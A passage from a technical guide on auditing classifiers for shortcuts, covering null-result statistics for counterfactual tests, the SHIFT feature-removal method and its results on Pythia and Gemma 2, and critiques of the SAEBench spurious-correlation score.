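A separate test is needed to show whether the classifier uses the unit. Suppose the classifier gives the web-only photographs an average probability of 0.55 for "garden spider". Setting the unit to 0.4 lowers this probability to 0.15, while an equally large change in a random direction leaves it at 0.54. The unit is then a causal mediator for a shortcut, because it raises the probability of "garden spider" for photographs of empty webs. The original label, "spider", would have hidden this, because a reviewer would expect a spider unit to promote the answer "garden spider".

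### What a null result is worth

Often the reviewer changes the suspected feature and nothing happens. Suppose someone changes the applicant's religion in 100 loan applications and every decision stays the same. If religion would change a share p of all such decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 100 independent pairs is

(1 − p)^100

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The result therefore excludes rates above 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. With n unchanged pairs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 pairs and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

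A rate of 3% can matter, because a bank that handles 10,000 applications a year could be making 300 decisions that depend on religion. Many of the hiring biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found were about this size. If a feature changed 2% of decisions, a test with 100 pairs would miss it completely about 13% of the time.

The limit also assumes that every edit worked. If the image editor removed the web in only 60 of 100 photographs, the reviewer has 60 useful pairs and the limit rises to about 5%. A hundred edits of the same ten applications provide less evidence than edits of a hundred different ones. The limit applies only to applications like those in the test, so it may not hold for an unusual group that the sample left out.

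If the model provides a score or probability, comparing scores is usually more sensitive than counting changed decisions, because the count misses shifts that don't cross the decision threshold. The reviewer can decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

Baer and colleagues did this in their study of highlighting, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant when correct highlighting fell from 100% to 85% or from 70% to 55%, so an ordinary significance test would not have distinguished the two steps. Only the lower step gave evidence that any difference was small, because there they could exclude a drop of 10 points or more. They couldn't do so for the upper step, where the 95% interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

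The tool can also be at fault. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise with simple spurious features but often find nothing on data unlike what they were trained on. The model with the planted shortcut is most useful here because it shows whether the tool could have found anything.

### Are the labels good enough to remove a shortcut?

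A reviewer can also test a set of labels by deleting every feature labeled as irrelevant to the task. If the labels are right, the model should stop using the shortcut and still do its job. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls this method SHIFT and tests it on the *Bias in Bios* dataset.

They trained a classifier to separate professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the answer perfectly, so nothing in the training data favoured profession over gender. The classifier was built on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT then had four steps:

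1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the important ones. There were 67.
2. Have a person examine the texts that activate each feature and the words whose probabilities change most without it, then judge whether the feature is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, for example because they promoted female-associated language.
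4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, accuracy for gender is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it ignored gender. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy for profession.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
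|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

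The human judgments did as well overall as choosing features by their measured effect on gender accuracy, and better for the worst group. Measuring that effect requires balanced data, which a reviewer often lacks. When the researchers tried the same method with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

Retraining is a demanding test of the labels because gender still predicts every answer in the biased data. The classifier could have relearned the shortcut from any gender feature that the reviewers had overlooked, but it relearned very little of it.

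But this was a fairly easy test of the labels. The first step had already measured which features mattered, so people only had to tell gender from profession. Gender is also easy to recognize from pronouns and names, unlike the hospital clues spread across a chest X-ray. With 55 of the 67 features removed, the labels didn't have to be precise as long as enough information about profession remained. A comparison with deleting 55 features at random would show how much people's judgments contributed.

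#### Larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

| Method | Profession, 2B | Worst group, 2B | Profession, 9B | Worst group, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
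| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |

Without retraining, SHIFT was now much worse than the simpler concept method. It had still removed the shortcut, since accuracy for gender fell to 51.6% and 52.8%. It probably did worse because the classifier had relied so heavily on gender that it had learned little about professions. Retraining taught the classifier to use what was left. So low accuracy after a deletion doesn't necessarily mean the labels were wrong.

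Yin and colleagues also propose a faster method, CircuitLasso, which selects the features by regression instead of intervention. With retraining, it reached 95.1% and 96.9% for profession. But regression can pick up associations that aren't causal. In a separate study of GPT-2, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. The researchers call this a spurious correlation, probably because the two occurred together in the training sentences.

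#### From test to benchmark

Later work turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reviewer with either a language model or a probe trained to detect gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, adopted the version with the probe under the name *spurious correlation removal*. The score is

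S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where the three values are the biased classifier's accuracy after and before the deletion, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. A score of 1 means that the deletion recovered everything the shortcut had cost. By this formula, the original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, and the result for the smaller Gemma model about 0.13.

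The automatic version no longer tests labels, because the probe selects the features and nobody has to name them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also dropped the human judgments and chose features by their measured effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data.

The score also has problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested it on artificial activations whose true features were known. An ideal autoencoder with exactly the right features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64). On real activations from Gemma 2, two of four autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained, even at the standard setting of ten features.

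Chanin advises against using the score, but researchers still use it, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). His results mean that a high benchmark score for an autoencoder is no reason to trust the labels on its features. The results don't undermine the original experiment, which measured what happened to one classifier on balanced data.

### When part of the procedure is impossible

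A reviewer of a commercial model often sees only its outputs. The reviewer can still edit inputs, make matched random changes and repeat each question many times, and *AuditBench* suggests that a wide variety of prompts can reveal more than access to activations. These tests can show that changing the applicant's religion changes the decision, but they can't confirm that a particular unit represents religion or carries its effect. The model's stated reasons give the reviewer more rival labels to test. If the provider won't allow tests on a comparison model, the reviewer can at least check that the edits and statistics work by planting a shortcut in an open model.

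Some features can't be separated, because no natural example has one without the other and any edit that removes one damages the other. In that case, an accurate label names the combination, such as "spider on a web". The report on the test should list what changed together, as researchers do when they build counterfactual texts from a simulation like LIBERTy.

A combined label may be enough if the features will also occur together wherever the model is used. If one might occur there without the other, as when a patient with a collapsed lung hasn't yet been given a chest tube, the reviewer should treat the question as open and look for even a few such cases.

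When several causes are each enough to produce the output, as with the street model that accepted a bicycle or a car, a reviewer can detect this by testing a version with neither feature. Testing every combination of ten features would take 1,024 versions. Removing each feature in turn from an input that has all ten, then adding each in turn to an input that has none, takes 22 versions, including the two starting points.

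The table shows what these two checks find for a model that responds to three features.

| The model's rule | Remove one of three | Add one to none |
|---|---|---|
| Only one particular feature matters | Changes for that feature | Changes for that feature |
| Any one is enough | No change | Changes |
| All three are necessary | Changes | No change |
| Any two are enough | No change | No change |

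Neither check detects the last rule, even though the output differs between the input with all three features and the input with none. Whenever these two outputs differ but no single change has an effect, the reviewer has to test changes in pairs.
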